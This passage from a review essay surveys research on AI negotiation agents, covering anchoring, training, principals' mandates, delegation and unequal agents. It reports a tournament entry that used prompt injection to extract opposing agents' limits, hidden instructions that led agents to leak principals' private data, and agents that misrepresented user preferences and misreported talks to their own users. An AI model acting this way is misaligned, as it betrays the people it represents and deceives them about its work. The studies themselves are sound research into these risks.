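Suppose a seller thinks the buyer wants a lower price and concedes 0.1 on it. If her two main terms are a high price and a late delivery, her gain is (−0.1 + 0)/2 = −0.05. If she also makes the delivery later by 0.3 in the same offer, her gain is (−0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.1. A good bargainer makes concessions mostly in offers like the second, where she gains overall.

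When the agents made a concession, their own gain was usually close to zero or negative. With Qwen, the gain was lowest for whichever side had the list. This measure misses cases where a seller concedes in one offer and gets something in return in the next. But the final deals also suggest that sellers got little for conceding. Sellers who gave up their preferred car model or interior got almost the same price, within $1,000 on average, as sellers who got their way.

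Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to fill in a template before each offer, naming something to give, something to ask for and the package that combined them. Among informed agents, failed negotiations rose from 13 to 20 percent, and the deals came no closer to Pareto efficiency. In one example, the buyer offered a 15 percent down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller replied by offering accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000, which was also a sensible trade but undid the buyer's.

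The instructions may have contributed to these results. Informed agents had instructions to treat the other side's critical items as leverage and never to give anything away for free. But every agent also had instructions that making a deal was important and that it should seriously consider accepting reasonable offers. An agent that follows the second set more closely will look accommodating even if it understands how to use leverage.

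### Opening prices and ignored leverage

In the 123 negotiations in which the two sides agreed on a sedan, the final price was only weakly related to how much either side cared about price. It was much more closely related to the first price proposed. Psychologists call it anchoring when a first number keeps later ones close to it. Nobody assigned the opening prices at random, so the correlation doesn't prove that they caused the final ones.

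Negotiations between flagship models show a similar pattern. Gemini 3 Pro claimed 82 to 92 percent of the surplus in its first offers. Liang and Xu found that it ended up with 54 percent as a buyer against GPT-5.2 and 57 percent as a seller. If opening high works this well, a principal may gain more by telling the agent to start with an ambitious price than by improving its model of the other side. But an agent still needs some idea of the other side's limit when asking too much can end the talks.

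An agent's leverage also depends on what each side can do if there is no deal. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models negotiate the price of a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000, and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. People in the same situation settled at a median of $230,000. The researchers then created six versions that put one or both sides in a strong or weak position. In one, the seller had another interested buyer and was in no hurry. In another, the buyer had other houses to choose from.

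GPT-4o-mini's median price was $225,000 in all six versions when the instructions included details of the house and the neighborhood. GPT-4.1-nano's median was $235,000 in five of the six, whether the seller was strong or weak. With o4-mini, the price was $226,300 when the seller was strong and $235,000 when the buyer was strong, so the side with the advantage got the worse deal.

These results are better evidence about leverage than about counterpart models, because the instructions described only a party's own position. The instructions also gave buyers a target price of $225,000, exactly the seller's limit, which may explain why so many negotiations ended at that price. Shah and colleagues conclude that better models don't negotiate better, but a comparison of four small models can't support such a general claim.

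### Newer models

These studies used older models. Zhang and colleagues tested newer ones in price negotiations with a simulated counterpart and also found that more accurate beliefs were not associated with better deals. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs about the counterpart's limit, urgency and temperament and got 60 percent of the surplus, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the least accurate beliefs and got 64 percent.

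Zhang and colleagues then gave some models extra information. In one condition, a model received the correct probabilities before every move, calculated by Bayes' rule from everything that had happened. In another, it received the counterpart's true limit, urgency and temperament. For comparison, the researchers wrote a program that calculated the best move from the same probabilities. They measured what fraction of the gap between each model and this program closed when the model had the extra information.

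The correct probabilities closed 1 percent of the gap for Claude Opus 4.7 and 18 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. They made GPT-4o-mini's results slightly worse. Knowing the truth closed the rest of the gap for Opus 4.7 and Grok, and about another half of it for Opus 4.6. GPT-4o-mini still gained very little.

The stronger models could therefore use a known fact about the counterpart but not a probability. An agent told that the student's limit is $75 can ask for $74, while one told only that the limit lies between $40 and $100 has to weigh a higher price against a lower chance of a sale. The program could do this, but it also had the formula by which the counterpart accepted or refused offers. The language models were given the probabilities of what the counterpart wanted but not this formula, so some of the gap may come from the missing information rather than from poor use of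 the probabilities.

Extra information can even reduce what an agent gets. All 13 models got less of the surplus, by about 1 to 6 percentage points, when the counterpart's messages reflected its real temperament than when the messages were neutral. Zhang and colleagues suggest that friendly messages led the models to concede too much and that pressure made them bargain erratically. The loss shrank for all 11 models they retested with real product prices from Amazon.

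Erdogan and colleagues found that exact knowledge of the other side's values helped one of OpenAI's GPT-6 models and harmed another, so these results don't settle the question either.

### Training agents to bargain

Another reply is that training can teach a model to use what it knows. In reinforcement learning, a model negotiates thousands of times, and behavior that earned more becomes more frequent. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained sellers based on Google's small Gemma 4 models this way. Their setting was much like Cosentino and colleagues', with seven to ten terms per contract, but neither side was told anything about the other's priorities.

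The sellers negotiated with Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra as buyers. A seller's score was its utility, between 0 and 1, or −0.3 if there was no deal. Training raised the 12-billion-parameter model's score from 0.525 to 0.601. Sonnet 5 and Terra scored 0.515 and 0.504 as sellers, so the small model was at least as good as they were even before training.

The trained seller may have learned to anchor negotiations with ambitious opening offers rather than to understand buyers. The 12-billion-parameter model named specific terms in its first message in 2.4 percent of negotiations before training and 77 percent afterward. If the buyers had accepted these later openings unchanged, the seller would have scored 0.74. However, a smaller model improved even more and opened with specific terms in only 21 percent of negotiations. Tabacof and Joglekar didn't test a simple program that always makes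 the same ambitious opening offer, which would have shown how much of the gain requires skill. They also didn't vary what the sellers knew about the buyers.

*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, 2026) provides better evidence that training can teach an agent to use knowledge. The trained seller faced several buyers with hidden budgets and learned to make probing offers to find out which would pay most. It earned substantially more than frontier models, partly because it consistently sold to those buyers. But choosing the right buyer is a simpler use of information than building a package of ten terms.

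Large gains from training don't necessarily involve modelling the counterpart. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a trained model with 30 billion parameters got more than twice the surplus of GPT-5.4, with most of the gain coming after it had learned to be persuasive. Training can also make a model less selective, as it did in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), where refusing a bad deal and accepting one both earned a reward of zero. An agent trained like this might sell the woman's bicycle for less than it is worth to her.

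An ordinary program can turn knowledge into gains without any training. The counterpart in *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) follows fixed rules. When researchers added a single sentence that revealed confidential information from an agent's side, the agent's normalised surplus fell by about 0.3. The loss was so large because the counterpart's rules specified how to use that information.

### When giving way is worth something

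An accommodating agent can still be a good one. When both sides in the car sale had the list, joint welfare rose by 0.052 and the deals moved closer to Pareto efficiency. With Qwen, buyers got all of this gain. With DeepSeek-R1, buyers gained 0.041 and sellers 0.029, although either gain could be due to chance.

A company that buys about as often as it sells could therefore benefit from a market in which all agents know each other's priorities, even if its selling agents often give way. A supplier may also accept a slightly worse deal this year to keep a customer for the next ten. The woman selling her only bicycle has no such reason to give way. If her agent concedes the Saturday handover, the student benefits and she gets nothing in return. She would have to state in her agent's mandate how much the student's satisfaction is worth to her, and few people would think to do that.

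Training an agent for its principal's own gain doesn't have to reduce joint value. When Tabacof and Joglekar used the lower of two learning rates, buyers lost about 90 percent as much as the two larger sellers gained. When they tripled the rate, buyers lost only about half as much as the sellers gained, so joint value rose.

### An experiment that could settle it

Li and colleagues propose varying how much agents know about each other before they negotiate. An experiment would also have to vary how agents choose their offers to separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of being able to use it. Some agents would get no information about the counterpart, some a true list of its priorities, and some a false list. Others would also learn how the counterpart decides. The false list is needed because a longer prompt may change an agent's behavior whatever it contains.

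For each kind of information, an untrained language model would choose the offers in one group, and a trained model would choose them in another. In a third group, a program would calculate the offer with the highest expected gain, and the language model would only write the message.

If only the program earns more with the true list than with no list, the language models lack a way to use information about the counterpart, and designers should add the calculation. If the trained model does better with the true list than with the false one, it has learned to use a counterpart model. If it does equally well with both, it has probably just learned a good general strategy, such as opening high. If no agent does better with the true list, knowing the counterpart's priorities is of little use in that market.

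The researchers would need to assign opening prices at random in some negotiations to measure how much anchoring contributes. The counterpart should have another offer, so that asking too much risks losing the deal, and the results should include failed negotiations. The experiment would also have to be larger than existing ones. Judging by the spread of results in the car sale, detecting a difference of 0.03 in a seller's utility would take about 500 completed deals per condition, while Cosentino and colleagues had fewer than 100.

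## How well does the agent know the person it acts for?

In most negotiation experiments, the researchers tell each agent exactly what its own side wants. The bicycle agent, too, knows that keeping the bicycle is worth $40 to the woman. In practice, people seldom write down their preferences so completely, so an agent may have to guess what its own side wants as well as what the other side wants.

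Mistakes about the principal can do more damage than mistakes about the counterpart. If the agent misjudges a buyer, it may ask too much and lose the sale, but as long as it refuses every price below the woman's reservation value, she can't end up worse off than with no deal. Suppose, though, that a neighbor has offered her $60 and she forgets to tell the agent. Her reservation value is now $60, but the agent's instructions still list $40. The agent sells to a student for $55, which is the most he will pay, so even a perfect model of him wouldn't have raised the price. The agent reports a gain of $15, although she is $5 worse off than if she had accepted the neighbor's offer.

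Knowing the principal should still be the easier task. She can answer questions, and she usually has good reason to answer honestly, except in cases like the repeated auctions where users gain by exaggerating. But she may not know which facts the agent needs, and every question uses some of the time she hoped to save.

### What a mandate has to contain

The limit is the easiest part of a mandate to write down, although it can change during the talks. Priorities are harder to write down because they matter only when two things the principal wants conflict. Suppose one student offers $62 for a Tuesday handover and another offers $58 for Saturday. An agent told to get as much as possible by Sunday could agree on Saturday night to the Tuesday handover. But the woman selling the bicycle is moving out on Sunday and would have to pay $10 to store it, so the Tuesday offer is worth only $52 to her.

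A mandate also has to cover what the agent may disclose. The woman's address is obviously private. Her move is less obviously sensitive, but a buyer who learns of it can infer that she can't wait.

Finally, the agent needs to know when to ask. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) uses a mandate with two thresholds. The agent may accept any deal above the higher threshold without asking, must ask about deals between the two, and must refuse any deal below the lower one. The woman might set them at $65 and $40.

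No mandate covers every situation. Economists call an agreement with such gaps an incomplete contract, and Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), in *Agentic Interactions*, apply this idea to the instructions people write for language models. An employer can partly make up for gaps in a contract with incentives, such as a share of the sale price. When instructions to a language model have gaps, the outcome depends on what the model was trained to do, which the principal can't inspect. Imas and colleagues call this risk "specification hazard".

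An interview can fill some of the gaps. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude interviewed employees about what they might want to sell and buy before it traded for them. But more accurate instructions aren't always more profitable. In Liang and Xu's supply negotiations, buyers using GPT-4o-mini earned more when the instructions understated their patience.

### One goal, many sets of instructions

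Imas and colleagues tested how much the instructions matter by having people write them for agents that haggled over a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so each pair had $4,000 to divide. Each participant wrote instructions for both a buyer and a seller, could test them in as many simulations as they liked, and received a bonus that rose with the surplus their agents earned. Other people negotiated the same sale themselves, making offers in real time.

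Imas and colleagues found that the agents' bargaining results varied at least as much as people's. The differences persisted when the same agents faced other counterparts, and they varied with who had written the instructions. This suggests that the model's own bargaining skill did not decide the outcome, because then the agents' results should have been more alike than people's.

In the study by Imas and colleagues, participants' personal characteristics explained about 17 percent of the variation, although the agents had no information about them. A numerical summary of the instructions explained 63 percent. Some of that fit may be due to chance because the summary contains many numbers, but the gap suggests that people's instructions mattered much more than their personal characteristics. Better models made little difference.

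Everyone had the same simple goal, so the variation can't reflect differences in what people wanted. Imas and colleagues attribute it partly to "machine fluency", the skill of getting an agent to pursue one's goal. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well agents learn what people want. But it shows that instructions can fail even when the goal is to maximise a single number, and most principals have more complicated goals.

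### A tournament of instructions

Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, compared instructions on a much larger scale. People from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for agents, which negotiated with each other more than 180,000 times. According to Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, entrants practised on the sale of a used lamp. In the tournament, their agents bargained over a chair, a rental contract and the terms of a job.

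Agents with warm (friendly and sympathetic) instructions did better on every main measure. Forceful agents were especially good at claiming value, but their longer conversations more often ended without a deal. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an entry called "The Art of the Deal", whose author told it to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents routinely walked away from it. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport above all else, then use everything it learned to get as much as possible out of the deal. It did well at both reaching deals and claiming value.

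Warmth seems to have worked by keeping the other side in the conversation. According to Walsh, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, cautions that warmth may matter less against someone with very poor alternatives, who will stay anyway. Entrants also chose their own style, and those who wrote warm instructions may have written better ones in other respects, so we can't tell from the tournament how much warmth itself contributed.

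The overall winner, "NegoMate", had instructions to prepare before each negotiation and keep its notes hidden. It had to consider its role and goals, the importance of each item, its price range and walk-away point, and the other side's likely priorities, then choose a strategy. Three of these five steps concern the agent's own side, and only one concerns the counterpart. Vaccaro and colleagues report that this agent ranked in the top 1 percent for creating value and second for counterpart satisfaction, as rated by the opposing agents. An agent can apparently gain a lot from organizing what it already knows about its own position.

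Another entry, "Inject+Voss", succeeded by extracting the information opposing agents had about the people they acted for. It used prompt injection, which means putting text in a message so that the other side's model mistakes the text for an instruction. Inject+Voss used this to ask the opposing agent for three offers, from its opening to its best and final one, and promised that the answer would stay hidden. Whenever the opposing agent later proposed something worse than it had revealed, Inject+Voss asked how it was supposed to accept that. Inject+Voss was among the best at claiming value, but in the bottom 12 percent for counterpart satisfaction.

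The tournament ranked agents on that satisfaction as well as on the value they claimed, so Inject+Voss fell behind overall. A woman selling her only bicycle might rank the two agents differently. She also faces a risk if the buyer uses an agent like Inject+Voss, because her own agent might reveal any limit she puts in her mandate.

### An adviser, a coach or a delegate

A principal can also stay involved and correct the agent as it goes. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of doing this with 243 people, who played the chip-trading game from Qian and colleagues' study in groups of three. Gemini 2.5 Flash provided the help, using instructions that had let it outperform people in simulations.

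Each group played three games in random order. In one, an adviser recommended a move, which the player could submit, change or ignore. In another, players drafted their own move and a coach commented on it. In the third, players could hand a turn to a delegate, which moved without giving them a chance to stop it. Players decided on every turn whether to use the help, and the other players couldn't see whether they had.

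The table shows which kind of help people wanted for future games, how much their groups gained, and the two traders' combined gain from each accepted trade. Group surplus is a percentage of the maximum possible, and people without AI had reached 54 percent.

| Kind of help | Preferred by | Change in group surplus | Gain per trade, offer made with AI | Gain per trade, offer made by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
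| Adviser | 44% | +0.6 points | $3.20 | $2.68 |
| Coach | 15% | +2.6 points | $2.90 | $2.75 |
| Delegate | 19% | +8.4 points | $3.29 | $3.11 |

Another 21 percent preferred no help. Only the delegate's effect was statistically significant (p = 0.033), and it was no longer significant after correcting for testing three kinds of help (p = 0.10). The groups without AI also came from the earlier study by Qian and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues kept the recruitment and pay the same but did not randomly assign anyone to play without help.

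Zhu and colleagues attribute the pattern to a "human filter". People weakened good proposals before passing them to the other players, whereas a delegate's proposals went through unchanged. People made about half of their offers without any help. When they took the adviser's suggestion, they changed it 29 percent of the time, more often to make the trade smaller than larger. After the coach's comments, only 31 percent revised an offer, and people kept their first decision to accept or refuse 96 percent of the time.

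People's edits to the AI's suggestions may explain part of the delegate games' lead over the adviser games, but they can't be the main reason for it. Offers made with the adviser gained nearly as much as the delegate's, and players accepted 158 of them, compared with 160 of the delegate's. The offers people made by hand differed much more between the two conditions. They account for nearly nine-tenths of the lead, calculated by multiplying the number of accepted trades by the average gain.

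Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegate's proposals improved the market for everyone. Players who never used the delegate to make an offer earned about 22 percent more than people in the earlier study, and slightly more than players who did use it. If the effect is real, people who don't use an agent get some of the benefit when others do. But the increase is not quite significant even before correction (p = 0.054), and players chose for themselves whether to delegate, so those who kept control may have been better traders. Players who went without the adviser's help showed no such gain, although the adviser had put just as many good trades on the market.

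Time pressure may also have contributed. Players had 60 seconds per turn, and the model took more than 10 seconds to answer, which left them less time to study a recommendation. They didn't need to study a move when a delegate made it for them.

### What the payoffs leave out

People who preferred the adviser often said that they wanted to keep control. The game's payoffs measure only the value of the chips, so a choice that earned people less money was not necessarily a mistake. Zhu and colleagues point out that people's usual one-for-one trades can show good faith and help build a relationship. At work, a person who hands a negotiation to an agent may also have to answer for the agent's errors.

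These players may have cared about being fair for its own sake, even though they were anonymous and could not benefit from a reputation for fairness. If they did, the agent had been told only part of what they wanted, and its proposals were good only by a standard that the researchers had chosen. People can correct this when an agent advises them, but not when they delegate the decision to it.

Some of the reluctance to use the AI probably came from uncertainty about it. The instructions deliberately omitted that the AI traded better than people, and players who trusted AI more at the start used it more. To separate the explanations, researchers could tell players how well the delegate performs and see who still refuses it. They could also let players state how much uneven trades bother them and have the delegate account for it.

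### When the user is there to ask

An agent may also bargain differently when it can consult its user. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports 11,200 negotiations with eight models in seven games, including the sale of a bicycle. In one condition, the agent's instructions included its user's preferences. In the other, the agent had to get them from a user played by another language model. It could consult this user during the talks, and the user had to approve the final deal. The agent's counterpart never had a user present.

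The side with a user earned 13.7 percent more on average. Its agent made more offers, 5.0 instead of 2.9, and smaller concessions. The gain was largest in games about a single price or sum, reaching 36 percent in one of them, and was not significant in the two games about dividing several kinds of goods. Much of the extra money therefore probably came from the other side, and the advantage might shrink if both sides had a user.

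The gain depended on what the user contributed. It disappeared when the user answered every question with a phrase like "I'll leave it to you", and about half of it remained when the user took part only in the opening conversation. So a short interview at the start may be the easiest way to improve a mandate.

But agents with a user also misrepresented their users' wishes more often. They presented a flexible preference as a fixed demand in 17 percent of negotiations, up from 3 percent. One user described a figure as a strong target rather than a minimum, but the agent told the other side it was "non-negotiable". This tactic was only weakly related to higher payouts.

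Agents misled their own users too. In 13 percent of negotiations, they misreported the talks or left out an important alternative. For example, one pushed its user to accept a price by falsely claiming that the seller had refused to go lower. Claude Haiku 4.5 committed some form of misconduct toward the user in half of its negotiations, compared with 1.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Errors and false pressure directed at the counterpart rose from 2.6 to 5.5 percent, and longer conversations explained only about a third of the increase.

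None of this misconduct was associated with better payouts. Much of it remained when the user said nothing, so having someone to report to seems enough to produce false reports. Pan and colleagues used a language model both to play the user and to identify the misconduct, and real users might ask harder questions or notice more.

### Secrets, consent and pressure

The misreports matter because consent protects a principal only if she knows what she is consenting to. Liu's SovereignNegotiation-Bench, which also tests how agents handle secrets, examines whether an agent asks for consent at all. Its standards come from the law of agency, which requires a human agent to be loyal, stay within their authority and keep confidences.

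Liu wrote 252 situations, such as refunds, medical bills and private sales, and ran each with seven kinds of counterpart. Some counterparts cooperated, while others invented deadlines, asked for facts they didn't need or hid instructions in their messages. Some documents required the principal's consent, and in 30 percent of situations the principal tightened her limit partway through. In a tenth of the situations no acceptable deal existed, so the right outcome was to walk away.

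An agent succeeded if it reached the right outcome without breaching any of the three duties. A program with fixed rules succeeded in 92 percent of the scenarios, although Liu wrote it with some knowledge of how the scenarios were built. The 17 language models had success rates from 6 to 75 percent. They closed many deals, but 48 percent of these involved at least one breach, which counting agreements alone would not have revealed.

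Sixteen of the 17 models revealed their principal's limit more often than they broke it, revealing it in up to 80 percent of negotiations. In one dispute, an internet provider offered a credit of $140. The agent asked for $165 but added that its client would complain to the authorities unless she got at least $145, and the provider settled on $145.

Hidden instructions raised the share of negotiations with a breach by 16 percentage points, more than any other kind of pressure. False deadlines and invented company policies made hardly any difference. One model gave out its principal's address and passport number after being told in a message that a compliance check required them. Of the agreements reached after the principal had tightened the limit in her mandate, 13 percent met the old limit but not the new one.

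These figures may overstate the danger. Liu tested open models of up to 120 billion parameters, with reasoning switched off or set low, but no frontier models. The simulated counterpart also exploited every revealed limit in full, which today's language models often fail to do.

### How much to approve

The value of asking depends on how likely the answer is to change the decision. Suppose the agent is choosing between the offers of $62 for Tuesday and $58 for Saturday, and thinks there is an even chance that a Tuesday handover would cost the woman $10. If it doesn't ask, it should take the Saturday offer, because the Tuesday one is worth $57 on average. If it asks, it can take $62 when Tuesday suits her and $58 when it doesn't, an average of $60. Asking is therefore worth $2, minus the inconvenience of interrupting her. If there is also a one-in-ten chance that both buyers leave while she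 decides, the expected loss is a tenth of her $20 gain, or $2, which cancels the benefit.

Approval at every step therefore makes sense only when the stakes are high or the agent knows little about its principal. Each time the agent asks for approval, she may weaken a good offer, as the chip traders may have done, or act on a false report from the agent. A program can reduce the risk from false reports by showing her the counterpart's actual messages and offers next to the agent's summary.

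Full delegation suits purchases that a principal makes repeatedly, such as Walmart's automatic replenishment deals. A single bad deal costs little, and the principal can correct the mandate before the next one, which isn't possible with a one-off sale.

Zhu and colleagues propose a veto window as a compromise, in which the agent holds a prepared deal for a set time and then completes it unless the principal objects. They did not test this, and they warn that the benefit will shrink if people feel they have to check everything. The counterpart can't treat the deal as settled until the window closes and may accept another offer in the meantime.

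Liu's two thresholds limit interruptions to deals where the principal's judgement is most useful. With thresholds of $65 and $40, the woman would hear about an offer of $58 but not one of $70. Ordinary code can enforce the thresholds. When Liu added such a check to one model, it stopped nearly all the unauthorised agreements. The check didn't prevent disclosures, because it didn't examine the messages, and the model's overall success rate did not improve significantly. A stricter design would keep the lower threshold in the code and never show it to the language model, so the model couldn't reveal it.

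## Who gains when some agents are better than others, and what may an agent do to win?

The woman selling her bicycle can write a careful mandate, but she has no say in which agent the student uses. If his runs on a better model than hers, he may pay less at her expense. A better agent can also reach a deal that a weaker one would have missed, which can leave both sides better off. Several experiments have let agents of different quality trade with each other, and their results give some idea of the size of each effect.

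### A market for colleagues' belongings

In December 2025, Anthropic ran a marketplace called Project Deal in its San Francisco office for a week. The 69 employees who volunteered each had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave, and their answers went into their agent's instructions. The agents then advertised over 500 items, haggled and closed deals in the company's messaging system, without consulting anyone. Afterward, people met to hand over the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

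Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's frontier model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smallest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead. Only one of the four markets was real, and nobody learned which until after a survey. It was an all-Opus market, and its agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The table shows how much difference the better model made.

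| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The median price was $12 and the mean was $20.05, so a difference of $2.50 is substantial. One seller's agent sold the same broken folding bicycle to the same buyer for $65 when it ran on Opus and $38 when it ran on Haiku. Anthropic cautions that the price estimates may be too high if Opus agents also found better trading partners. But finding a buyer who pays more because he wants the item more is a real improvement, whereas charging the same buyer more only moves money between colleagues.

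The extra deals may not have been a gain for the market as a whole either. Agents closed 782 deals across all four versions. The three markets that didn't count averaged about 199, more than the 186 in the real one, although two of them included Haiku agents. These totals aren't evidence that a market full of better agents closes more deals. Opus users may have made some of their extra deals by getting to the same goods before Haiku users did. The number of deals is a crude measure, though, because one well-matched trade can be worth more than three poor ones.

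Participants rated deals made by the two models as almost equally fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other. When they ranked what they had bought and sold in each market, 17 ranked their Opus result higher and 11 ranked their Haiku result higher. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents may not realise they are worse off.

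The survey is weaker evidence for this than it looks. If 60 percent of people really preferred their Opus result, a survey would need roughly 200 people to show it reliably. The fairness scale ran from 1, unfair to one party, to 7, unfair to the other. If the two ends stand for buyer and seller, an agent that charges buyers too much and pays sellers too little could still average 4, the midpoint. People may also have cared more about what they got than about a few dollars. One agent, for example, bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. On the other hand, ordinary customers have even less chance of noticing a bad deal, because they see one agent and one price, while the survey showed participants the results of all four markets side by side.

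In Project Deal, asking for an aggressive agent made no significant difference. Aggressive sellers' items sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for that, the difference shrank to about $1 and could have been chance. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less. Anthropic notes some tension with the car-sale experiment by Imas and colleagues, in which the instructions mattered a lot. One possible reason is that Imas's participants wrote their own instructions, while Project Deal built everyone's from an interview with Claude, so people who were bad at writing instructions weren't at a disadvantage.

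The participants were volunteers from one company who were mostly spending the company's money. They also had to keep working with each other, and one asked for an agent that would not seem like a haggler. Strangers might have instructed their agents differently.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) repeated the idea with books that employees wanted to give away. Colliander (2026) reports some of the results in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, an article in the Swedish business paper Realtid. The 201 participants came from six offices. Half of the agents had instructions to be ruthless, and the other half also had to see that everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents scored only 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Upgrading an agent from Haiku to Opus made six times as much difference.

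Participants also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could check how well their agents knew their taste. After a five-minute chat, an agent put 61 percent of pairs of books in the same order as its principal, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortfall to agents' limited knowledge of what their principals wanted, rather than to poor trading. When people want different things and no money changes hands, a longer interview could therefore help almost everyone, which improving an agent's bargaining skill cannot do.

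### Shoppers and shops

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had agents negotiate the prices of cars, electronics and real estate. Both agents knew the list price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer's budget ranged from 20 percent above the list price to 20 percent below the wholesale cost, so in some cases the right outcome was no deal. Nine models played both roles.

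Zhu and colleagues measured how much a principal loses by using a weak agent. They compared 39 negotiations that every pairing in the table had completed, with DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model.

| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Average discount from list price | Change in average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | (baseline) |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | +2% |
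| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | −8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −7% |

These are percentages of the price, so they understate the effect on a shop's profit. Suppose an item with a list price of $100 costs the shop $80. If the buyer uses DeepSeek-R1 and the discounts match the averages in the table, a shop that also uses DeepSeek-R1 makes a profit of about $14, while one that uses GPT-3.5 makes less than $3.

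Weak buyers lost less, partly because discounts were small to begin with. Even DeepSeek-R1 got only 6.1 percent off when negotiating against itself. The seller's model also mattered more across the whole experiment. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, the discount varied by only 2.6 percentage points between the best and worst buyers, but when it was the buyer, the discount varied by 14.9 points between sellers. So someone selling a car may lose more by using a cheap agent than someone buying a car.

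The weaker models also broke their principals' limits. As a buyer, Qwen2.5-7B overspent at a rate of 11.8 percent, compared with 1.7 percent for DeepSeek-R1. As a seller, Qwen2.5-7B sold below cost at a rate of 7.9 percent, compared with 0.5 percent for DeepSeek-R1. No model overspent when its budget was at or above the list price, so the risk of overspending is to principals whose budgets are below the list price.

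When principals had large budgets, some agents paid more than the list price, often after the seller asked for their budget and they revealed it. The seller then used that number as its asking price. Agents with large budgets also settled sooner, and the average discount was almost 9 percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. Part of that difference may arise because a buyer with little money can only complete a purchase at a large discount.

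Zhu and colleagues' agents bargained only over price, so one side's gain was always the other's loss. The experiment could show money moving to the side with the better agent, but it could not show whether better agents create value by finding terms that suit both sides. It also used models from 2025 and earlier, and newer models break limits less often.

### From worse deals to greater inequality

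The argument that unequal agents will deepen inequality has four premises:

1. Agents that run on better models get better deals, at least partly at the other side's expense.
2. People and companies with more money will have the better agents.
3. Those with worse agents will not notice, or will not be able to switch.
4. They will lose more than people already lose by bargaining for themselves.

Project Deal and the study by Zhu and colleagues both support the premise that better models get better deals at the other side's expense. Neither tested how far this holds for deals with many terms, where a better agent might also leave the other side better off.

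The link between money and better agents is plausible but less certain. Zhu and colleagues imagine shoppers who run a small model on their phones and bargain with merchants who use large models in the cloud. A flat fee for a better agent would also favour people who spend more. Suppose the better agent costs an extra $20 a month, or $240 a year. If it saves 2 percent, as in the consumer study, a household would have to bargain over $12,000 of purchases a year to recover the fee. If it saves 12 percent, which is $2.45 as a share of Project Deal's mean price, the household would need about $2,000 of purchases. A wealthier household is more likely to reach either amount, and would then save more in dollars.

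People can't switch away from a bad agent unless they know it is bad. A buyer who pays $65 has no way of knowing that a different agent would have paid $55. Project Deal's survey is also evidence, though only weak evidence, that people don't notice when their agent is bad. Reviews and published tests could help, as they do with other products whose quality buyers can't judge for themselves.

There is the least evidence on how agents would compare with the way people bargain today. Some people already haggle much better than others, and many never haggle at all. Project Deal and the consumer study compared good agents with bad ones, and neither included people bargaining for themselves. To find out whether agents would deepen inequality, researchers would have to give people with different incomes and skills the agents they could afford, and compare their results with what they achieve alone.

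The biggest winners may be companies that see both sides of a deal. Manchon (2026), in *AI agents are deciding who captures the value*, describes a University of Oxford analysis of more than 1.5 million Uber trips in Britain. After Uber introduced a new pricing algorithm in 2023, passengers paid more, while drivers' hourly earnings fell from over £22 to just over £19 after inflation. Uber's share of the fare rose from about 25 to 29 percent. Uber said it did not recognise the figures, and other changes over the same period could have contributed. Even if those figures are wrong, Uber has the advantage Manchon describes, because it sees what the passenger pays and what the driver earns on every trip, while each of them sees only one figure. A platform that supplied both the buyer's and the seller's agents would be in a similar position.

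A seller can also profit from guessing well what buyers will pay, without any bargaining. Manchon cites a test from December 2025 in which 437 volunteers ordered the same groceries through the delivery company Instacart. At one shop in Washington, D.C., a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Instacart said the prices were random and used no personal data, and it ended the tests within two weeks of the report. But such tests show a seller how much more people will pay before they stop buying. A single customer can hardly detect the practice, but a shopping agent that compared prices across many customers could.

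### Help for people who don't haggle

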